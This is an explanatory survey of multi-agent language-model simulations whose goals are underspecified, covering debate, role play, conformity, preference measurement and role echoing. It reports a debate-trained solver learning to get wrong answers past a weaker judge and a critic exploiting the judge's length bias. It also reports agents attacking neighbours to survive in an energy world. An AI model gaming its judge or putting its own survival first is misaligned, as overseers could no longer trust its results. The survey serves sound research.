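# Debate and role simulation among language models whose goals are not fully specified

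## What these simulations are and how a goal can be left unspecified

A multi-agent simulation with language models is a program in which several models, or several copies of one model, exchange text over many turns. Researchers build these programs to work on hard questions, rehearse negotiations and imitate small societies. The instruction writers usually specify who each participant is and what the conversation is about, but they often don't specify which results would be better. The participants still talk, bargain and agree. When they settle on an answer, it may be unclear what the answer was supposed to achieve.

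### Models, agents, prompts and roles

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation. It stores nothing between calls. To turn it into an agent, a builder wraps it in ordinary code that calls it repeatedly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agent as a model plus this code, which it calls a "harness". The harness assembles the text for each call, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for (such as a web search or an order form), stores the result and starts the next turn.

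The prompt is the text that the model receives in one call. It normally holds the builder's instructions, a role and a record of earlier events. A role is the character, job or relationship that the prompt assigns, such as "you are the purchasing manager of a bakery". The model has no memory of earlier calls, so an agent's past consists of whatever the harness puts in the prompt. Agents' shared history is the part of that record that several of them receive. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, so much of what makes them separate participants is the builder's choice of what each one sees.

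Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that interact with one another. An assistant given a vague goal can ask its user to clarify it, but in a simulation the other party is usually another agent, which has no better information about what the builder wanted.

### One debate, step by step

The basic procedure for multi-agent debate comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, but builders still follow the same outline. One of their examples is a school problem: how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies?

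Each agent first answered alone. One agent set up the wrong equation, tried values and arrived at 225. The other worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gave the correct answer, 595. The harness then copied the answers into each agent's prompt and asked for an updated response. The first agent accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and changed its answer to 560, while the second stayed at 595. After one more exchange, both gave 595. In their main experiments, Du and colleagues ran three agents for two rounds, mostly to save money.

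*Multi-LLM Debate*, by Estornell and Liu, describes the procedure formally, writing *z*ᵢ(*t*) for agent *i*'s response to question *x* in round *t*. In round 0, each agent sees only *x*. In every later round, it sees *x* and all the responses from the previous round. A function extracts the answer from each response ("blue" from "during the day, the sky is blue"), and the debate stops when these answers agree or when it reaches a fixed last round *T*. If the agents still disagree then, the builder needs a rule for choosing an answer, and a majority vote is common. All agents receive the same input in each round, so if they also run on the same model, only the randomness in text generation makes their responses differ.

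Du and colleagues reported that debate produced more accurate answers than a single agent did, though Estornell and Liu cite later experiments in which debate did worse than one model alone. The wording of the prompts is more relevant to the question of goals than these results are. Du and colleagues first prompted each agent for a solution, then for an update, either "based off the opinion of other agents" or using that opinion "as additional advice". The second wording produced longer debates and slower agreement. Neither wording specifies whether an agent should try to persuade the others, look for their mistakes or seek common ground. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so.

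This sparse instruction does limited harm in the gem problem because there is one right answer and any agent can check the arithmetic. If the question were which supplier to choose, the same request for an updated response would give the agents nothing to update towards.

### A town of twenty-five roles

Role simulation gives the agents no question to answer. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues placed 25 agents in Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with a café, a bar, a college and a pharmacy. They described each agent in one paragraph. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The harness split each paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece as one of the agent's first memories.

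From then on, each agent kept a record of what it saw, did and heard. This record soon became too long for the prompt, so a formula picked the entries to include. It added up three scores: recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the entry was last used; importance, which the model rates from 1 to 10; and relevance, which is how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The researchers scaled each score to between 0 and 1 and weighted all three equally. Park and colleagues therefore specified weights for what an agent recalls, but none for what it should pursue.

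The harness also prompted the model two or three times a day to draw broader conclusions from recent entries, and it stored those as memories too. Each agent began the day with a plan of five to eight items, which the model broke down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When something happened nearby, the harness described it and prompted the model to decide whether the agent should react and, if so, what "an appropriate reaction" would be, with no other standard for the choice.

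The researchers gave a few agents intentions at the start. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, planned to hold a Valentine's Day party, and Sam Moore planned to run for mayor. Over two days of game time, with no further steering, the number of agents who knew of the candidacy rose from one to eight, and the number who knew of the party rose from one to thirteen. Park and colleagues checked these figures against the agents' records to exclude agents that only claimed to have heard. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three said they had conflicting commitments, including a painter busy with a coming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had not included the party in their plans for the day.

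The set-up gives no way to judge whether Isabella's party succeeded. Her intention fixed a time and a place, but it included no measure of a good party and no ranking of the party against the rest of her life. Park and colleagues measured believability instead. They had 100 people rank interview answers from the agents, from cut-down versions of the agents and from human role-players, and the full agents came first. This ranking evaluates the simulation, not how well any agent did by its own standards. The lack of a fuller goal also showed in Isabella's behaviour. Other agents proposed a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event for the party. She rarely refused such ideas, though they had little to do with her character, and in time she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suggested instruction tuning, the training that makes models follow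 requests, as a possible cause.

### Four ways to specify a goal

Economists and decision theorists describe a goal with utility, a number for each outcome that indicates how much an agent should prefer it. An agent should choose an outcome with utility 6 over one with utility 5. A complete utility function ranks every outcome the agent could bring about. Most prompts fall far short of this, in different ways. The table uses the example of a purchasing agent that must choose between suppliers' offers.

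| Kind of goal | What the builder writes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit payoff | Score each offer as 0.7 × savings + 0.3 × goodwill; take the highest | Nothing, once savings and goodwill have a scale |
| Several aims without weights | Save money and keep the supplier's goodwill | How much of one to give up for the other |
| Vague aim | Get a good deal | What counts as good |
| No aim | You are the purchasing manager; a supplier has written to you | Which outcomes matter at all |

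A prompt can combine these gaps. Smallville had roles with no aim and, on top of them, a few planted intentions that were vague.

Researchers can measure how much such gaps reduce performance when they have a full version of the task for comparison. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 48 computer tasks with parts of the information made vague or removed. In one task, the full instructions tell the agent to give a precise count of the lines in a file. With an ambiguous goal, the agent is told to give a suitable summary, and with a missing goal, it is given the file's name but not told what to produce. Across five models and four harnesses, agents completed 77.0% of runs with full instructions, 25.9% with an ambiguous goal and 13.8% with a missing one.

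Those figures slightly overstate how helpless the agents were, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply and so could not finish. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had then performed as it did with full instructions. Completion rose to 32.5% for ambiguous goals and 38.0% for missing ones, which reverses their order. One likely reason is that agents ask about an obvious gap more often than about a vague phrase. The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* that real users arrive with incomplete or even inconsistent goals, and that current models act on them too early in shopping, coding and office work.

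*AM-Bench* could count failures because its builders kept a record of the intended task. A simulated negotiation or town often has no such record because its builder never decided what the best outcome was, so there is nothing to score the results against.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company writes this instruction for its purchasing agent: get a good deal, and be helpful to the supplier. Two offers arrive. Offer A saves 8 points of money and earns 2 points of goodwill. Offer B saves 5 and earns 7. Let *w* be the weight on savings, between 0 and 1, and let goodwill have the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Then

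U(A) = 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*

U(B) = 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*

Offer A is better when 2 + 6*w* is greater than 7 − 2*w*, which means *w* must exceed 0.625. A company that puts 70% of the weight on savings should take A, and one that weighs the two aims equally should take B. The prompt doesn't give *w*, so either choice is consistent with it.

An agent that chooses a compromise still picks a range of weights on the company's behalf. If a third offer saves 7 and earns 5, its utility is 5 + 2*w*, and it beats both others only when *w* lies between 0.5 and 0.75. A weight also means little until someone fixes the units. If the company counted each point of goodwill double, A would need a *w* above 0.769 to beat B. Using a weighted sum is itself an assumption. The company might have meant "take the cheapest offer that leaves the supplier reasonably content", a rule with a threshold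 and no weights, which could rule out A however much it saved.

Suppose two such agents debate the choice, one arguing from the savings and the other from the relationship, and every fact they cite is true. Exchanging facts exposed an error in the gem problem, but here there may be no error to expose, because the agents disagree about *w*. If they still converge, the weight came from something other than their instructions, such as an inclination left over from training. Anagnou and Salge (2026) call such an inclination an emulated stake in *In Search of Machine Normativity*.

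Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that builders should give groups of agents their objectives in ordinary language rather than as numerical formulas. When people ask robots to "collaborate efficiently", they mean smooth handoffs, little duplicated effort and graceful recovery from failures. A formula of the form *r* = *w*₁ · task completion + *w*₂ · collision penalty + … loses most of that meaning. A language model uses extensive background knowledge to interpret a phrase like "a good deal", and a badly chosen formula can be worse than a vague phrase. In one of the paper's imagined examples, robots earn points by picking up and dropping the same screw.

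But the best evidence Su and colleagues cite, a system called EUREKA, supports the opposite conclusion. In EUREKA, GPT-4 turned verbal descriptions of robot tasks into reward functions that beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The robots still trained on numerical rewards, which the language model had chosen. Using ordinary language moved the choice of weights from the engineer to the model, where it is harder to see. Su and colleagues concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models may turn the same words into quite different rewards.

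### Debate with a payoff

The word "debate" had an earlier and stricter meaning in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the agent that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

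AI Safety via Debate gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and did not need to, because each player had a reason to bring up the fact that would hurt the other's case.

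Irving and colleagues' case for honesty in debate starts from the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a player who lies will tend to lose, because the opponent profits from exposing the lie and has the easier job. The best play for both sides is then to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. This would be a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and training through repeated self-play should move the agents towards it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version with a computer program as judge. The first player's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second player's is 1 minus that probability. Where a suitable debate protocol exists for a class of questions, the player arguing for the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff.

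Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both agents when both are honest. They rejected this rule because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it, so the agents could collude on statements that are consistent with each other but all false. Debate protects against this by giving Alice a reason to find the flaw in Bob's argument.

A reward does not by itself make a player honest, because the judge may be easy to fool. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − *r*. Compared with training a solver alone against the same judge, debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6%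 to 74.7%. The larger benefit was that accuracy held up for much longer under debate, whereas the lone solver learned to get wrong answers past the judge and its accuracy fell. Yet in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them.

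The procedure of Du and colleagues has no judge and no winner, as they note when comparing it with the 2018 proposal. The argument that debaters will be honest depends on a payoff for winning, so it does not apply here. The rules do not reward an agent for finding a flaw, nor do they penalize it for giving up a correct answer to match the others or for agreeing on a mistake. They also define no optimal strategy to compare an agent's behavior with, so an observer cannot tell whether an agent that gave way was persuaded or just went along with the others.

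Adding a line to the prompt about points for the winner restores only part of this. It gives the agents an explicit reward and lets an observer keep score. But in the 2018 argument, the reward acts during training, over many games in which lying loses and so becomes less common. A finished model that only reads the rule in its prompt has not had that training, and it may play to win or stay agreeable. Kenton and colleagues did apply the reward through training, and accuracy rose even when they had prompted the players to behave in misaligned ways.

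## What agents act on when the prompt names no goal

The two purchasing agents in the previous section had no rule for weighing savings against goodwill, yet they could still have agreed on a supplier. Anagnou and Salge call whatever decides such a choice a stake. By their definition, an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing changes or is threatened, even if the agent has no feelings. Because a language model has no body to keep alive, they think it only acts as though things matter to it, as it might when playing a character.

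### Where a stake comes from

A builder can put a stake in the prompt, which Anagnou and Salge call a context-level stake. Their example is a naming game in which two agents each gain 100 points for picking the same name and lose 50 for picking different ones. The stake lasts only while its text stays in the prompt. Its effects are fairly predictable because the builder chose the numbers.

An emulated stake is encoded in the model's parameters, so the agent has it in every simulation. Some emulated stakes come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text and picks up human habits, such as siding with a majority. Others come from fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Fine-tuning can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. Nobody chose these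 stakes for the simulation, and they may not suit it. For example, a person may give way to colleagues to protect a reputation, but an agent may give way even in a one-off simulation, where it has no reputation to protect.

Value-laden instructions lie between the two because they are in the prompt, but the model supplies the judgment of what is desirable. One of Anagnou and Salge's examples is a warning that nobody will listen to an agent that makes inappropriate remarks, which has an effect only if the model already treats being heard as desirable. Most role descriptions work the same way. "You are the purchasing manager" states no aim, but the model can infer one from the many texts about purchasing managers it has learned from.

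A model asked only to make a choice can still act as if it had a stake in the outcome. In a 2025 experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between human-written and machine-written product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. The models preferred the machine-written versions more often than human raters did, although the prompt offered no payoff.

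### Scripted peers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that many volunteers went along with confederates who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts this experiment to text. The model answered after reading a prompt in which up to nine earlier participants all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, so a switch to the scripted answer counted as conformity. They also asked opinion questions and compared the model's final answer with its first.

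The experiment covered four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2), each in a base version with only pre-training and an instruction-tuned version. All of them conformed to the scripted participants' answers to some degree, and conformity rose with the number of participants. When the participants gave random answers instead of unanimous ones, the accuracy of the tuned Llama model barely changed, so the dialogue format alone was not the cause. The models conformed more often on questions where they had been less confident at the start. Llama also tended to conform less in subjects where it was more accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 across 57 school and university subjects. A single dissenter reduced conformity, even when the dissenter's answer was also wrong.

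Instruction tuning lowered conformity in all four families. The drop was sharp in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and slight in the other two, which had conformed little to begin with. Anagnou and Salge infer that the tendency to conform came from pre-training. Du and colleagues had instead suspected that training on human feedback made their debaters agreeable. A test by Zhu and colleagues also counts against that suspicion, at least for one small model. Base Llama repeated a user's false belief on 63.2% of trivia questions, and the tuned version did so on 25.2%.

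But some of this conformity may not be social. Zhu and colleagues examined which parts of the prompt most influenced Llama's answer and found that the model gave too much attention to the repeated answers. When they replaced the list with one sentence stating that all earlier participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially. Both prompts report the same majority, so an agent with a stake in agreeing should conform about equally to each. The drop suggests that the model was partly continuing a repeated pattern, a tendency one would expect to be strongest in base models. A harness that pastes ten matching opinions into a prompt may therefore push an agent towards agreement more strongly than one that summarises them.

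Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* that the frontier models they tested still conformed to a false consensus. They put a single question to a model many times, with and without that consensus, and compared the two distributions of answers.

### A vote on fruit

People conform for at least two reasons: they may think the others know better, which psychologists call informational conformity, or they may want acceptance, which is normative conformity. Most of Zhu and colleagues' questions had right answers, so their design cannot separate the two. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a question with no right answer, which was whether a group should display a banana or an apple in its meeting room.

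The researchers told the model that it was in a meeting with 19 other people, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that the few colleagues it had asked preferred the other. They then asked it to vote. They changed one sentence of the prompt at a time, ran each version 120 times, and swapped the fruits to cancel out any bias toward apples.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Compared with | Models that conformed more (of six) |
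|---|---|---|
| The ballot is named and visible to all | The ballot is secret | 4 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | It will not count | 5 |
| The colleagues are regular teammates | They are strangers who will not meet again | 4 |
| The colleagues have seen the room | They have not seen it | 5 |

The named ballot hardly changed how often GPT-5.1 conformed, but the model conformed much more when the vote would count in a review. None of the four sentences changed how often Llama 3.1 8B conformed. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time on a named ballot, so the regular teammates could not raise its rate further.

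The sentence about the review is a clear value-laden instruction. It doesn't specify which vote would please the reviewer or that a good review is worth having. Five models favoured agreement, as if both points were obvious. This is better evidence of a social stake than the Asch-style test because the social consequences changed while the number of repeated answers stayed the same.

The influence could also extend to irrelevant details. Four of the six models sided more with a speaker whom others had endorsed in earlier discussions. Three also sided more with a stranger whose shirt was the same colour as that speaker's, though one sided less with the stranger.

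The 120 repetitions make these results look firmer than they are. Three of the models ran with the randomness setting at zero and two at 0.1, so most repetitions would have produced the same vote. The experiment also tested only a few wordings, and a different choice of fruit, meeting or phrasing could change which models respond. The agents never interacted, since their colleagues were only lines in the prompt.

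### A bar and a library

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used agents that met one another. The El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994, concerns a bar that is pleasant only when it is less than about 60% full. If everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone comes and the bar is crowded. In simulations with conventional programs, attendance tends to fluctuate around 60%.

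Takata and colleagues placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle and ran them for 1,000 steps. At each step, an agent chose a move, a message to nearby agents and a note to itself. The prompt described the place and gave no task. Agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable or "not comfortable due to crowding". The bar became crowded at 12 agents, but the agents weren't told this threshold.

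Most agents walked to the bar. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. Agents inside the bar chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded, and those that stayed on had usually been there longer. One agent repeatedly stepped out to make room for others. In one run, agents began adding hashtags such as "#collaboration" to their messages, and the tags spread through the group.

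Takata and colleagues conclude that the agents developed a spontaneous motivation to go to the bar, but their control experiment suggests only that agents approach the sole landmark on an empty grid, whatever its name. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", agents still went there, but one by one and without gathering first. The word "bar" led them to form groups before entering, and "together" was prominent in their messages. The agents also had a reason to leave, because the prompt called a crowded bar uncomfortable.

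Takata and colleagues also report that agents outside the bar stayed put 39.0% of the time when it was uncrowded and 81.2% when it was crowded, which they describe as waiting for conditions to improve. But the harness gave agents outside no information about crowding, and messages did not pass between inside and outside, so those outside could learn of it only from an agent that had left. A simpler explanation is that the bar filled up later in each run, when the agents still outside may have been the ones that had settled into groups.

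*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), a later study of the same problem, points out that Takata and colleagues did not vary the model's size or compare its performance with analytical baselines.

### Agents that die at zero energy

Sugarscape is a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple programmed agents gather food on a grid. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a version with language models. Moving used 2 units of an agent's energy and staying in place used 1. Agents died when their energy ran out. The prompt stated no goal but listed actions the agents could take, including sharing energy, using 150 units to reproduce, and killing a neighbour to take its energy.

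When food was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. In the harshest test, two agents were side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate did not change.

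These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials per condition. In that case, GPT-4o would have gone from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing. It could at least as easily suggest the opposite, since a robust instinct should persist despite a sentence that leaves the energy rules unchanged.

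The prompt was also less neutral than it looks. At every step, an agent received a status report with its "Age (steps survived)", a list of its descendants and a record of who had attacked it. A model trained on many descriptions of games can read these lines as a scoreboard. The prompt also asked for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". Anyone building a simulation without goals has to check the status report for implied goals as carefully as the instructions.

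In another test, Masumori and Ikegami did give agents a task, which was to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. On a safe route, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell to 33.3% in all three, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. These fully compliant models advanced about 6.7 steps on average through the poison, against 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, which suggests that many died on the way. An agent that cared only about the treasure would therefore also have had reason to hesitate, so refusing does not prove that an agent put its life above the task.

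### Recognition and association

Anagnou and Salge consider the evidence from the bar and the energy world weaker than the evidence on conformity. The El Farol problem is widely discussed in the text that models learn from, so GPT-4o may have recognised it and reproduced the expected ending. Takata and colleagues found that shortening "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" made no fundamental difference, but a model could still recognise the structure. The energy world result may reflect ordinary language, since most writing treats death as something to avoid and a model that predicts text will tend to produce avoidance once the word appears.

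The library result partly answers the first worry. The structure of the problem stayed the same but the behaviour changed, which a memorised ending would not predict. However, the result supports the second worry, because the behaviour followed the associations of a noun. On Anagnou and Salge's account, an emulated stake comes from those associations, so they don't make the behaviour unreal, but they do limit how far it carries over. An agent that avoids the word "die" may not avoid an equivalent loss under another name.

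An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the words and the consequences independently. In one version, an agent at zero energy would "go inactive" and never act again. In another, it would "die" but return unharmed on the next step. If the agent protects its energy only in the second version, it is responding to the word rather than the consequence. For the bar, the builder could put the same problem in an unfamiliar setting and move the threshold from 60% to, for example, 25%, so that a remembered solution would be wrong. Testing several models, each in base and tuned versions where available, would show whether GPT-4o is typical and which stage of training is responsible. Audits of whether a model recognises the experiment can then support the behavioural result.

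### Stable preferences in single models

If models bring their own stakes to a simulation, those stakes should be measurable before it starts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure them in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt showed two outcomes and told the model to reply "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the two outcomes in reverse order.

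They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. A close fit across all pairs means that one ranking explains most of the choices.

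The fit improved with model scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied trade-offs that no developer would have specified, such as GPT-4o's exchange of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

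Critics object to measuring models' preferences with forced choices. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that high-level results from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate once a model could answer that it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends", did so for between 48.2% and 100% of stated preferences. A forced choice does show how an agent breaks a tie, which matters when, for example, a buyer in a simulation has to sign one of two contracts. But it doesn't show that the agent cares much about the result, and a change of wording can easily alter a weak preference.

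Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an option improves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer a better version of that outcome, but on average only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences had no reversals of this kind. Larger models did not reliably do better, and in the GPT-5.4 family, letting the model reason first helped more than size did. When models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they nearly always chose the better one, so the reversals did not come from confusion about which was better.

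Ajayi and colleagues' measure fails a sequence for one small dip but passes a flat line. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of sequences with a significant upward trend, 58.0%. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for a tuned version without reasoning. That gap may partly reflect the scoring method, because they read the base model's answers from its probabilities, where tiny dips are likely. Across models, most sequences did trend in the right direction, so the preferences look real but imprecise.

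*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether these preferences affect anything besides the choices used to measure them. It first reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the work for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks did leave room for better work, since work prompted with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, and work from models called "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

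By Anagnou and Salge's definition, those rankings were not stakes in this setting, because changing the outcome did not change the work. Funding a harmful cause did seem to be a stake, since the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor when winning would fund one. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

The null result is less reassuring for debates and negotiations because it concerns how well a model writes, while agents in a debate mostly choose, recommend and refuse. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which measured preferences predicted a model's refusals and its advice on donations. An agent's preferences may therefore determine which supplier it recommends, even if they don't make it try harder.

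### Finding an agent's default stakes

Anagnou and Salge propose comparing behaviour under value-laden instructions with behaviour under a matched prompt that supplies an explicit payoff. A builder could do this for the purchasing agent with two prompts. One contains only "get a good deal, and be helpful to the supplier". The other adds the earlier weighted sum, with a stated value for *w*, the weight on savings. Everything else stays the same, including the role, the offers and their order.

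The offers should vary so that each choice narrows down the weight. Offer A can keep its 8 points of savings and 2 of goodwill, while B still saves 5 but earns a varying *g*. A is better when *w* is greater than (*g* − 2)/(*g* + 1). For *g* values of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, this threshold is 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.7. If the agent without a formula picks A for the first three values and B for the last two, it is acting as if *w* lay between 0.5 and 0.625. The runs with a formula serve as a check. If the agent doesn't switch where the stated weight requires, it is misreading the offers or ignoring the payoff, and the implied weight means little.

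Criticisms of *Utility Engineering* suggest that the builder should swap the order of the offers, reword the prompt, and include runs in which the agent may answer that it has no preference. The builder should also check that improving an offer never makes it lose to one it previously beat. If the implied weight varies widely across these runs, the agent has no stable default, and the wording of the final prompt will largely determine the outcome.

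Running the same prompts on the base and tuned versions of a model helps to show where a tendency towards goodwill comes from. If both versions show it, it probably comes from pre-training, and if only the tuned version does, fine-tuning is the likelier cause. This works only for models whose base version is public. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so the builder has to write the task as a document to complete, and should give the tuned version the same document.

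These tests use one agent at a time. Anagnou and Salge also call for runs in which agents can reward or penalise one another, because a stake that looks harmless in a single agent may have larger effects once other agents can act on it.

All of these runs should measure what the agent does, such as the offer it signs, the energy it gives away or the vote it casts. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may respond to a penalty by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before. If a harsher penalty changes only the apology, it has not affected anything the agent has a stake in. The builder should still keep the messages to compare them with the actions. A purchasing agent might promise to protect the relationship and then sign the cheapest contract every time, a default that its messages alone would hide.

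## Writing the roles and instructions

A role prompt can specify five things: the agent's character, its relation to the other agents, what it knows that they don't, what it should achieve, and when it should stop. The model fills in whatever the builder leaves out. Tests on a single agent can reveal some of these defaults, but others show up only when a second agent replies.

### Character and relation to the other agents

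A job title is the shortest way to give an agent a character, but Li, Hammoud and colleagues found early on that titles alone didn't keep two agents in their roles (*CAMEL*, 2023). They paired two GPT-3.5 agents, one to give instructions and one to carry them out, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer building a trading program. In some conversations the programmer began giving the orders and the trader followed them, which they called role flipping. In response, they described both roles in each agent's prompt, added the line "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!", and ended any conversation in which the agent meant to follow instructions gave one. The documentation of CAMEL-AI, the project that grew out of this work, still lists guards against role flipping, infinite loops and vague replies.

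Later models have the same problem. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent, about hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. They call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its role and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, a customer agent running on OpenAI's o3 wanted to buy battery cells, and the seller replied that it had no details in its catalogue. The customer then wrote "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and offered the seller 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

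GPT-4o read each completed conversation and flagged echoing in 5% to 70% of them, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in each of the three kinds of trade. As a participant, GPT-4o echoed in 58% of conversations about car sales but 17% of those about industrial supplies, and GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and extra reasoning effort made no difference. On average, echoing began between the seventh and eighth turns, so a short trial run could miss it.

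These rates are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures, because they depend on which model does the judging. When four models judged the same sample of conversations, GPT-4o flagged 28.0% and GPT-4.1 flagged 46.2%.

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested three versions of the role description. The first gave only a title, the second added what a customer wants, and the third added that the agent was "not responsible for the hotel's business success". Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at about the same high rate with all three, while the OpenAI models responded unevenly. The researchers conclude that echoing has a deeper cause than the prompt.

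The hotel prompt may still have contributed. Every version told the customer, "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which is true of a hotel but not of a guest. The title "customer agent" is also close to "customer service agent". A builder should check that each line of a prompt could apply only to the role it describes.

"Echoing" may also cover two different failures, copying the partner's role and falling back on the service role learned in training. The battery buyer took over the seller's job. But in a hotel conversation, the customer agent wrote that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. Both hotel staff and AI assistants talk like this. If agents only copied their partners, sellers should slip into the customer's role as often as customers slip into the seller's, yet customer agents accounted for more of the echoing.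 That fits a model falling back on the service role, although the experiment tried far fewer seller models than customer models.

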